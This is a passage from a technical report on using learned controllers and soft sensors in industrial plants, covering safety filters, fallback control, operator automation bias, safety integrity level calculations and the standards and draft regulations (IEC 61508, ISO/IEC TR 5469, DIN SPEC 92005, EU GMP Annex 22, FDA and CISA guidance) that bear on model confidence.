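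A safety filter corrects the learned action instead of replacing the controller. If the learned controller proposes cutting steam by six steps and only two are safe, the filter allows two. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that filters can chatter, or switch rapidly between corrections. This would wear out a valve. Developers can also train the filter, but the certificate in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not yet cover uncertainty in the system. The paper leaves use on real equipment to future work.

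Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Their version retrains the controller after an unsafe action and later lets it resume. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robotics paper, returns control once the system is safe and stable. A plant should set the return threshold well below the take-over threshold, or control will keep switching between the two controllers. It should also wait for a laboratory result before returning control, because the simple controller may have steadied the process without correcting the model.

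### How operators respond

Many of these responses depend on a person noticing low confidence and acting sensibly. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this in a process-control simulation with 24 participants. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check its diagnosis against the process data, but they checked too little. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it were ones who had checked especially little. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked more, though still not always enough.

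Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid against available evidence. It suggests that a plant should include examples of wrong estimates in operator training and should not count on an operator's veto as an independent safeguard.

Displaying a system's confidence in each case can help its users. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with a neural network that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the network's overall reliability, and half saw its current confidence. The pilots who saw its current confidence stalled less often and were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working. But the experiment comes from aviation, where the consequences of a decision appear within seconds or minutes.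 An operator who waits eight hours for a laboratory result has far fewer chances to learn what a confidence score means.

People can also misread an interval. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) found that some people mistook the ends of a temperature forecast's interval for the day's high and low. An operator could read "0.24 to 0.36%" as the range over which the gas fluctuates. "Chance of exceeding 0.40%: one in eight" is harder to misread and more directly relevant to the operator's decision, but it too needs testing with operators.

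Warnings about low confidence add to the alarms that operators already face. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. Under EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guideline, about one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is manageable in steady operation. The two statistics described earlier for unusual readings together produce about 29 false alarms a day, so five models with such checks would use up the whole allowance. It seems better to reserve alarms for cases where the operator must act, and to show other changes in confidence on the display.

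The remaining problem is operator skill, because operators have to take over from the model when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who rarely control a process lose the ability to do so, yet automation leaves them the hardest cases. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) provides more specific support from a simulator experiment with 16 airline pilots. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures without automation. This suggests that plant operators should practise diagnosing problems as well as moving valves. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

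### Learned control in working plants

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Google, 2018) is one of the fuller public accounts of confidence limits in a working control system, though not one used in manufacturing. It describes neural networks that choose cooling actions every five minutes. The software discards low-confidence actions, and the local control system then checks the chosen actions against its own limits. Operators can take over at any time, and control passes automatically to conventional rules if the AI breaks a safety constraint. Google reported average energy savings of about 30% but gave no calibration results for the confidence scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the scores contributed to safety.

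In the clearest case from chemical manufacturing, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation column in a Japanese plant for 35 days. It operated valves that staff had previously adjusted by hand, and the plant adopted it for regular use the following year. This is good evidence that learned control can work in production for long periods. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when confidence is low, because weeks of acceptable product don't show how the controller would behave outside its valid range or whether a fallback would take over in time.

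## Can calibrated confidence count towards a safety integrity level?

If the model, the operator and the fallback controller all fail to stop an upset, the plant depends on its safety functions. Engineers have to show that such a function will almost always act when the process needs it, and they grade the required reliability by safety integrity level (SIL). A function that failed 1% of the times it was needed would qualify for the lowest level. The 1% miss rate of a model's well-tested 99% intervals is not comparable, because it is measured over all cases in ordinary operation rather than over the rare upsets in which a safety function has to act.

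### What the levels require

IEC 61508 covers safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry. IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants and IEC 62061 applies it to machinery. Machine builders can also use ISO 13849, which grades safety functions in performance levels from a to e. IEC 61508 sets these bands for dangerous failures:

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: failures per hour |
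|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. The low-demand column applies to functions with at most one demand a year, such as most shutdowns, and the hourly column to those that act more often or all the time.

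The shift unit can supply an example. Excess carbon monoxide mainly threatens a catalyst, but a large excess could also endanger people. By the heat of reaction given earlier, each extra percentage point would warm the methanation reactor by roughly 70 °C, which could eventually weaken the vessel. Suppose the plant wants a shutdown that diverts the gas if carbon monoxide passes 1.5%, and that such an upset occurs once in ten years (these figures and the others for the ammonia plant below are invented). Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the usual formula for the frequency of the hazardous event:

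$$w_{HE} = w_{IE}\prod_i p_i$$

Here $w_{IE}$ is the frequency of the initiating event, and each $p_i$ is the failure probability of one protection layer. The layers must be independent of each other and of the initiating event. If the plant tolerates an overheated reactor once in 2,000 years and the shutdown is its only protection layer, then $0.1 \times p \le 0.0005$, so the shutdown may fail on at most 0.5% of demands, which is in the SIL 2 band.

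### Where model error fits

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic faults. A temperature transmitter that burns out is a random failure, and engineers can measure how often it happens. If dangerous failures that nobody notices occur at a rate $\lambda$ of one per million hours, and technicians test the transmitter every $T = 8{,}760$ hours (once a year), the average probability of failure on demand is about

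$$\frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{10^{-6}\times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0044$$

A systematic fault has a definite cause in the design, the software or the procedures, such as a programmer typing 15% instead of 1.5% as the shutdown limit. Every copy of the program will fail to trigger a shutdown at 1.5% every time, and only a change to the design removes the fault. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard's first part, the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. Developers instead follow prescribed methods of specification, review and testing, which are stricter at higher safety integrity levels. If they meet all the requirements, they may claim the target failure probability.

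The error of a learned estimator is mostly systematic. Two copies of a model make the same mistake, and a restart does not remove it. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, whether right or wrong. But reviewers can't find the mistake in a line of code, because no specification lists the correct output for every combination of 26 readings. Careful development reduces the error but does not remove it. Sensor noise also makes the estimate vary between similar upsets, even though no component has failed.

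Pai nevertheless defines a failure probability for such a model $f$, by adding up the probabilities of the inputs that it gets wrong:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ \text{is wrong}\}\,P(x)$$

For a shutdown, $P(x)$ has to be the distribution of inputs during demands. Suppose two plants use the same model but have different kinds of upset:

| Cause of the upset | Chance that the model misses it | Share of demands in plant A | Share of demands in plant B |
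|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of steam flow | 1% | 50% | 80% |
| Cooling failure between the stages | 2% | 30% | 18% |
| Impurity that no instrument measures | 50% | 20% | 2% |

The model fails on 11.1% of demands in plant A, which is too many for SIL 1, and on 2.2% in plant B, which is within the SIL 1 band. A burnt-out transmitter would miss all three kinds of upset, so its failure probability does not depend on the mix. A supplier can therefore print a failure rate on a transmitter's data sheet, but a learned estimator's failure rate applies only to a stated mix of upsets.

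### Why a 99% interval is not a 1% failure probability

Suppose the shutdown acts whenever the upper end $u(X)$ of the model's 99% interval $[l(X), u(X)]$ passes 1.5%. The interval's coverage and the probability of failure on demand are then

$$P\left(l(X)\le Y\le u(X)\right) = 0.99, \qquad \mathrm{PFD} = P\left(u(X) < 1.5 \mid Y > 1.5\right)$$

The first probability averages over ordinary operation, while the second covers only cases where the true value $Y$ is above the shutdown limit. The plant collects six laboratory results a day, or 21,900 in ten years, and perhaps one of these comes from a demand. If the interval missed the true value then, coverage would fall by less than 0.005 percentage points. Coverage could therefore be 99% even if the shutdown failed on every demand.

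The coverage figure can also make the model look worse than it is. About 219 of those 21,900 results fall outside their intervals, but nearly all are close to 0.30%, where an error of a few hundredths of a percentage point has no effect on a shutdown at 1.5%.

The gap can be large. The 90% intervals of Gao and colleagues missed nearly 20% of out-of-control batches, and a safety function that missed demands at that rate would not reach even SIL 1. Those batches were a quality problem rather than a safety problem, but a shutdown also has to detect unusual cases that are scarce in the calibration data.

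Calibrating the interval on upsets alone would solve this in principle, but the conformal rank formula requires at least 99 upsets that are exchangeable with the next one for a finite 99% interval. Collecting them would take about 990 years at one upset every ten years.

### How many demands would be enough?

A shutdown's own record provides more direct evidence. If its true failure probability were $p$ or higher, the chance of handling $n$ independent demands without a failure would be at most $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability is below $p$, the plant needs

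$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$, this gives 299 demands without a failure. For $p = 0.001$ it gives 2,995, or about 3,000. The last column of the table assumes that 30 similar plants, each with one demand in ten years, combine their records:

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free demands | Years at one demand a year | Years for 30 plants |
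|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 (SIL 1) | 29 | 29 | 10 |
| Below 0.01 (SIL 2) | 299 | 299 | 100 |
| Below 0.001 (SIL 3) | 2,995 | 2,995 | 998 |
| Below 0.0001 (SIL 4) | 29,956 | 29,956 | 9,985 |

A single plant with one demand every ten years would need 2,990 years to support a SIL 2 claim. Evidence accumulates faster for functions in continuous use, but their targets are stricter. Supporting a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (SIL 2) takes about three million failure-free hours, or 342 years.

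These figures are optimistic. A single failure in the record raises the number of demands required from 299 to 473. The target also applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. If the valve and the logic account for 0.0055 of the allowed failure probability of 0.01, the model's share is 0.0045, which takes 665 demands to demonstrate. The demands must also be independent, so 300 one-minute readings from five upsets count as about five demands. Five successes support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 45%.

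Retraining restarts the count, because the new model may fail on upsets that the old one handled. If this plant retrains every year, most versions will go out of service before a demand occurs.

Technicians can't easily create artificial demands either. They can test a gas analyser by feeding it a reference gas, but a soft sensor has no gas inlet. They could replay the readings from an old upset, which would show that the software still works but not that those readings still correspond to the same gas content. A simulator could produce 3,000 upsets in a few days. But if 2% of real upsets have causes that the simulator leaves out, even a perfect score on the simulated upsets cannot support a claimed probability of failure on demand below 2%.

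### What the AI documents add

The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so following it cannot qualify a safety function for a SIL.

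TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by technology class and usage level. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards don't fully cover Class II technology, but other known methods can achieve the necessary properties. No sufficient set of methods is yet known for Class III. A linear formula with a few physically meaningful inputs might qualify as Class I, while a neural network such as the ammonia model would more likely fall into Class II.

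The usage levels describe how closely the AI is tied to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the ammonia plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The estimate triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model reports a suspect thermocouple |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning program proposes the shutdown logic |
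| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A model suggests extra test cases to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Software that saves steam and so causes more upsets |
| D | Outside, and kept from having any effect | An estimate used only in a monthly cost report |

Most of the soft sensors and advisers discussed so far belong in level C. A displayed estimate does too if operators change the steam flow because of it.

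The ISO/IEC report's discussion of uncertainty concentrates on gaps in the training data. The report warns that models are incorrect if the data leave out important cases, and that further learning from common cases can steer a model away from rare but real ones. The protective measures it lists include detection mechanisms that trigger switching, supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, diverse redundancy and statistical evaluation. Calibrated uncertainty could help with switching and evaluation, but neither use turns a stated interval into a probability of failure on demand.

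The same two organisations are still preparing binding rules. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is developing them as a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies. The 2025 draft of the third edition covers Class I software, and covers Class II only together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. It mentions Class III only to explain that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs such software. IEC's final vote on the first part is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If the new edition is published before the requirements in TS 22440 are ready, it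 will provide a route to a SIL for Class II neural networks, but developers will not yet be able to use it.

### The case for no credit

Many safety engineers would keep learned models out of safety functions and claim no risk reduction for them. Khlaaf (2023) gives one of their main arguments in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*: software failures are systematic, so trying to measure software safety through random failure rates is technically infeasible and does not help find the design problems that cause them. Khlaaf considers these methods even less suitable for machine learning.

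A simpler instrument is often available. In the ammonia plant, a thermocouple in the methanation reactor directly measures the temperature, which is the hazard. With the transmitter figures used above, it would fail on about 0.44% of demands, and technicians can test it every year. If the shutdown uses only the thermocouple, the safety argument does not depend on whether the carbon monoxide model is calibrated, has drifted or is being used outside its valid range.

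Critics object that leaving a model out of the shutdown doesn't stop it from affecting the shutdown's workload. ISO/IEC use exactly this case, an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, as their example of usage level C. Suppose the shutdown fails on 0.5% of demands, and software that saves steam raises the number of demands from one in ten years to one a year:

$$0.1\times 0.005 = 0.0005 \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad 1\times 0.005 = 0.005$$

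The reactor now overheats once in 200 years instead of once in 2,000, although the shutdown is unchanged. To restore the original risk, the shutdown would have to fail on at most 0.05% of demands, which is in the SIL 3 band.

The objection is correct, but it applies only to a no-credit position that ignores the demands the model causes. IEC 61511 requires engineers to count the control system as a possible cause of upsets, and doesn't let them assume that an ordinary one fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A learned controller could fail far more often, so this limit is not an estimate of its failure rate. A plant that claims no credit for its model therefore still has to estimate how many demands the model will cause.

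Calibrated uncertainty is more useful for estimating the demand rate than for the shutdown itself. Ten years without a demand show with 95% confidence only that demands occur less than about 0.3 times a year. Smaller excursions are much more common, so engineers can use a calibrated model to predict how often the outlet will pass 0.60% at the new steam setting and check the prediction within months. A rise in these excursions would be a good reason to suspect a rise in demands. But extrapolating from 0.60% to 1.5% would be risky, because large upsets often have different causes from small ones.

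### The case for limited credit

Others would give a learned model some credit if conventional equipment limits the harm the model can do. They can argue that the no-credit rule means losing protection against hazards that no ordinary instrument detects. ISO/IEC likewise value AI in safety functions for its potential to provide new ways of reducing risk.

Pai shows how engineers could set a numerical target for a learned component. His example is a braking aid for taxiing aircraft, in which a neural network detects no-entry signs in camera images. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot is still the main safeguard, so the permitted rate is one in 1,000 flight hours. After the analysts divide this among the parts of the system, the learned component may fail to detect a sign in at most about one in 5,000 flights. Further logic raises the alert only if enough of 12 successive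 images show a sign. The example is good evidence that a learned component can have a meaningful target, but it comes from aviation, concerns a backup whose failure has minor consequences, and does not show that a real network would meet the target.

In the ammonia plant, engineers could let either the thermocouple or the learned estimate trigger the shutdown, without letting the estimate block it. Suppose the thermocouple channel misses 0.5% of demands and the learned channel misses 10%. If the two were independent, both would miss only 0.05%, a tenfold improvement. But the model also uses temperature readings. If one in five failures of the thermocouple channel also blinds the model, for instance through shared wiring, the combined figure is

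$$0.005\times(0.2 + 0.8\times 0.1) = 0.0014$$

The improvement is then less than fourfold, and the shutdown stays in the SIL 2 band. A diverse channel earns more credit if it shares fewer sensors with the conventional one, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate.

The learned channel can also shut down a healthy plant. If it checks once a minute and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it will cause a needless shutdown about every two years. Each restart has its own hazards, so the engineers have to subtract that added risk from the channel's benefit.

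Field evidence accumulates slowly, which limits the credit further. Thirty similar plants could support a miss rate below 10% after about ten years, if they never change the model and it never misses a demand. They would need a century to support SIL 2. IEC 61511 sets a similar limit for ordinary control equipment, which may count as a protection layer but only for a risk reduction of up to ten. Crediting a learned monitor up to the same limit seems defensible once the ten-year evidence exists, provided the monitor has its own sensors and a conventional shutdown behind it. Until then, a plant can install the monitor for its practical benefit and leave it out of the SIL calculation.

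## What do measurement, quality and legal rules already ask for?

A soft sensor that is not part of any safety function can still help decide whether a batch meets its specification or whether a medicine goes on sale. Measurement guides, medicines rules and product law apply to such decisions, but they differ widely in how much they require a plant to know about its model's confidence.

### The uncertainty budget of a measurement

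Laboratories follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, from the same committee as JCGM 106. Schmitt (2024), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, describes its procedure in three stages. First, the laboratory writes down a measurement model, a formula that links the quantity it wants to the quantities it reads. For carbon monoxide by gas chromatography, a simple model compares the sample's peak area $A$ with the peak area $A_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference gas of known content $c_{\text{ref}}$:

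$$Y = c_{\text{ref}}\,\frac{A}{A_{\text{ref}}}$$

Second, the laboratory works out how uncertainty in each input affects the result. For independent inputs $X_i$ and a nearly linear model $f$, the rule is

$$u^2(Y) \approx \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_i}\right)^2 u^2(X_i)$$

where $u$ is a standard uncertainty, meaning an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Third, it documents the result, usually with an interval of two standard uncertainties on each side, which covers about 95% if the errors are normal.

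The list of contributions is called an uncertainty budget. Here is one for an outlet content of 0.30%, with invented figures:

| Source of uncertainty | How the laboratory knows it | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Peak area of the sample | Scatter of repeated readings | 0.020 |
| Peak area of the reference gas | The same scatter, averaged over 16 readings | 0.005 |
| Content of the reference gas | The supplier's certificate | 0.010 |
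| Combined | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.023 |

The laboratory would report 0.30 ± 0.046%. The budget also shows that averaging four readings of the sample would halve the first contribution and lower the total to 0.015. Even unlimited readings of the sample would leave 0.011, because they don't reduce the contribution from the reference gas.

The certificate links the result to other laboratories' measurements through traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty. For example, the gas supplier may prepare the reference gas by weighing it on a balance calibrated with weights that have been compared with a national standard. Without such a chain, a laboratory could precisely repeat a wrong value, as with the faulty reference gas described earlier.

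### Can a model's estimate count as a measurement?

Manufacturers usually measure a few parts from a large batch and draw conclusions about the rest. Schmitt argues that a model could virtually measure every part, and that established quality rules could apply to these measurements once their uncertainty is known. One such rule, ISO 14253-1, narrows the acceptable range by the measurement uncertainty, much like the guard bands in JCGM 106.

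Schmitt compares measurement uncertainty evaluation and Bayesian prediction stage by stage. Both involve defining a quantity, carrying probability distributions through a model and obtaining a distribution for the result. The mean of a Bayesian model's prediction corresponds to the measured value, and its standard deviation corresponds to the standard uncertainty. The prediction's variance is the sum of average noise and disagreement between plausible models, as in the earlier sections. Schmitt concludes that the two uncertainties are equivalent and that quality management can use them in the same way.

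The two results have the same mathematical form, and the GUM's supplement already allows laboratories to calculate uncertainty by random simulation. But Schmitt also lists differences. Inputs to a physical measurement come from sensors with known uncertainty, while a model's inputs often come from uncalibrated sensors on the shop floor. The algorithm infers the distributions of the model's inputs from the training data, so the engineer doesn't assign them. Different algorithms can also give different uncertainties for the same data, and nobody has established the limits within which each one works. Servicing a workstation or replacing a tool can invalidate the model.

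For that last problem, Schmitt assumes that "a well-tuned algorithm will provide a large uncertainty estimate" when the assumptions fail. Schmitt does not test this claim, and the evidence is against it. Most of the methods that Lawal and colleagues tested gave intervals that were far too narrow under hard shift, and catalyst ageing may change neither the readings nor any uncertainty computed from them.

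The equivalence therefore fails under shift. If the outlet rises to 0.45% because the catalyst has aged, the chromatograph still measures 0.45%, since its formula depends on peak areas and a reference gas. The learned model's formula is linked to the reference gas through old laboratory results, and that link holds only while the readings relate to the outlet gas as they did when engineers collected the training data.

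A plant can partly correct this by adding an entry for drift to the model's uncertainty budget, as laboratories do for instruments between calibrations. Suppose regular comparisons with the laboratory would catch any bias above 0.032 percentage points in either direction, and all smaller biases are equally likely. The remaining bias then has a standard deviation of $0.032/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.018$, and including it raises the model's standard deviation at normal load from 0.032 to 0.037. The plant has no basis for such an entry at a load where it has never taken a sample. Treating the estimate as a measurement seems reasonable inside the valid range, as long as the comparisons continue.

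The paper's interval for virtual measurements also contains a slip that would affect anyone who programs the method as printed. The formula multiplies the coverage factor by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which would turn ±0.064 into ±0.002.

### A specification for uncertainty in machine learning

DIN SPEC 92005 (DIN, 2024), published by the German standards body, is the only document covered here that is devoted entirely to uncertainty in machine learning. One chapter gives requirements and recommendations under 12 headings, including statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence, the sources of uncertainty, the factors that influence it, whether people can understand the results, and how the rest of the system uses them. An annex lists common calibration metrics and correction methods for both categories and continuous quantities, so it also applies to soft sensors.

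The specification is probably most useful to a plant as a checklist for buying a model. A buyer could ask the supplier how it meets the requirements under each of the 12 headings and which calibration metric it used. The requirements chapter takes up about four of the 46 pages, so it cannot replace a test plan with sample sizes and operating regimes. The two worked cases cover drone landing and traffic-sign recognition, not manufacturing.

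DIN issued DIN SPEC 92005 through its PAS ("publicly available specification") procedure, in which a temporary group writes the text without the full consensus needed for a DIN standard. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. Some members of the group had a stake in particular methods. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the group's deputy chairman, Michael Kläs, came from the institute that developed the uncertainty wrapper, and the specification includes wrappers among its examples. Kläs admits to some bias in recommending the specification.

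### The draft annex for medicines

Medicines makers may soon have to follow more specific rules. In July 2025, EU inspectors and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, published *Annex 22*, a draft annex to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A soft sensor for protein content like that of Reyes and colleagues would fall under it if a factory used the estimate to control product quality.

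Section 3 of the draft requires a detailed description of the model's intended use, including all common and rare variations in its inputs. The manufacturer should divide these inputs into subgroups where that makes sense, for example by site, equipment, material or type of defect. Under section 5, the test data must include enough cases from every subgroup for adequate statistical confidence, but the draft gives no number. If each subgroup needed the 299 error-free cases that support an error rate below 1%, five subgroups would need 1,495. The draft advises against using generated data to make up for missing cases.

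Such tests can reveal errors hidden by a good average, such as those at start-up. Grouping by defect severity works for counting the serious defects a model finds, but not for testing interval coverage, because the severity is known only afterwards.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, gives an example of what can go wrong without such groups. A drug company used a model to rate the risk of deviations from procedure. The model had been trained on data from a factory for sterile products, and the company then used it at a packaging site. When none of the words it had learned, such as "sterile", appeared, it rated the event as low or medium risk. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site, and some of those events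 should have been rated high. This is one anecdote about an unnamed client, but it shows how people who check outputs one at a time can miss that a model is being used outside its valid range.

Under Section 9, on confidence, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable. The model should have a threshold so that it predicts only when suitable, and the manufacturer should consider an "undecided" outcome for very low scores. This is abstention as described earlier, although the wording does not require it.

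The draft does not require the score to be calibrated. The summary in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) mentions "calibrated confidence thresholds", but the word "calibrated" does not appear in the draft. Suppose a model inspects 1,000 vials, gives a confidence of 99% each time and is wrong about 50 of them. If the acceptance criterion is 94% accuracy, the model passes and its scores are logged, even though its error rate is about five times the 1% implied by those scores.

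In defence of the draft, a threshold can work without calibration. If 40 of a model's 50 errors lie among the 100 vials with the lowest scores, flagging those 100 as undecided reduces the error rate among the rest to 1.1%. For this purpose the scores only have to rank the cases correctly. Calibration becomes necessary once an operator reads the score as a probability or an engineer uses it to set a guard band. The draft leaves the choice of test metrics open, so a manufacturer can voluntarily include one for calibration.

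The draft's examples also fit classification better than estimation. They include decisions such as "accept" and "reject", but the draft doesn't define a confidence score for a concentration. The probability that the concentration is outside its specification would be a sensible choice, since a threshold on that probability is easy to interpret.

Once the model is in operation, section 10 requires the manufacturer to regularly monitor its performance and check whether its inputs are still within the described range, using defined metrics for input drift. A plant needs both checks because input monitoring alone could miss catalyst ageing. Any change to the model, the system or the process must go through change control, and the manufacturer must justify any decision not to retest.

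Where people make the final decision, the draft allows less testing of the model but requires more control of the operator. The manufacturer has to monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process, and may need to have every output reviewed. Under a separate clause, the model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process, so they have no baseline for this comparison.

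### Methods that adapt or draw random numbers

The draft covers only models that are static, meaning they do not adapt to new data during use, and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, other models, explicitly including generative AI and large language models, should not be used in critical applications. Both requirements affect the uncertainty methods described earlier.

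A model can return a probability distribution and still meet the second limit. A trained Gaussian process or deep ensemble gives the same mean and variance for the same input every time. Monte Carlo dropout does not, because it switches off different units on each pass. If the estimates from single passes have a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points, the average of 64 passes still varies by about 0.01 percentage points from one run to the next. A batch close to the threshold could be accepted on one run and undecided on the next.

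Engineers can make the outputs repeat exactly by randomly drawing the 64 sets of weights, or the 64 patterns of switched-off units, once before validation and storing them for use in every estimate. The error from using only 64 draws remains, and testers have to count it as part of the model's error.

The draft's restriction to static models is harder to satisfy. Adaptive conformal inference and rolling windows change the interval width after each laboratory result, so the draft, read literally, would exclude them even if the estimator never changes. A manufacturer could recalculate the widths at fixed times and evaluate each update as a change, but this would lose some of the fast response that makes these methods useful. Gao and colleagues got their best coverage by retraining every five batches, and evaluating each new version at that rate would be a heavy burden.

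The restriction still has a good reason, because a model that keeps changing is soon no longer the one that the manufacturer tested.

### What followed the workshop of 2026

The consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final document by the end of 2026. ISPE, an engineering society, was among those that asked the drafters to remove the restriction to fixed, deterministic models.

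EMA then invited experts to a workshop, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed one for the drafting group the next day. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* announces the workshop and lists its questions, including how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, what should happen when a safeguard fails or detects uncertainty, and whether such models should remain excluded from some critical decisions regardless of safeguards. In EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry associations lead all six topics, so the drafters probably heard a strong case for a wider scope.

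EMA has not committed to widening the annex's scope. The agency said it was still considering the results of the consultation and expected a report from the workshop. Drapeau sees the workshop as a sign that the exclusion of generative AI may be relaxed, but calls this a personal interpretation. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026.

A binding text may also come later than the end of 2026. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors' work plan is to give the European Commission a final text by then. The Commission still has to publish it.

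### How the American approach differs

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about drugs. It sets out seven steps: define the question the model will help answer, define the model's context of use, assess the risk, plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

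This approach could allow a method that Annex 22 would exclude, if the evidence suits the context. A soft sensor like the ammonia one, with daily laboratory checks, has less influence than one that replaces the laboratory, so it would need less evidence. But manufacturers have to work out for themselves whether calibration matters, whereas Annex 22 at least makes every manufacturer that uses a critical model consider a confidence score and a threshold.

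FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists ten principles developed with EMA and published in January 2026. They include a clear context of use, risk-based performance assessment and life cycle management, but none is specifically about uncertainty.

Existing American law applies to factories that use AI. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) notes that current manufacturing rules do not specifically address AI but are flexible enough to accommodate it. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA based the letter on an ordinary rule about the duties of quality units. A company therefore cannot excuse a bad specification by pointing to the lack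 of an AI rule.

### Guidance for control systems

Outside medicines, the guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 comes closest to a common set of expectations for AI in plant control. It warns that models can drift when new data differ from their training data or when the production process changes, and it advises plants to update and validate models regularly. It also calls for every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control.

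A manual failsafe works only if operators keep practising manual control. The plant also has to gather new evidence for each version, and the guidance does not resolve the burden this creates when updates are frequent.

The guidance advises plants to sign contracts that require suppliers to tell them if they find that a model can give improper advice, and that let plants switch AI features off. It also advises plants to ask whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI. It illustrates this with a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The model's targets include 25% less downtime, and its false alarms must be rare. The guidance gives no figure for how rare they must be or for how often a predicted failure should turn out to be real, and a calibrated probability of failure would supply both.

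The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions, which is consistent with the exclusion in the draft annex. They note that these models can invent plausible but false data and that developers usually build randomness into their answers. They describe predictive models as typical of a plant's operating levels and language models as typical of its business networks. None of this is legally binding.

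### Machinery law and the AI Act

EU product law is binding but covers only certain equipment. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers assemblies with moving parts and a drive, so it would cover a compressor in the ammonia plant but not the shift reactor, which has no moving parts.

Annex I of the regulation lists products that a manufacturer may not certify without an assessment involving an independent organisation, called a notified body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines that contain such systems. The wording clearly covers a component that keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether it covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze, so a manufacturer should settle this with a notified body early.

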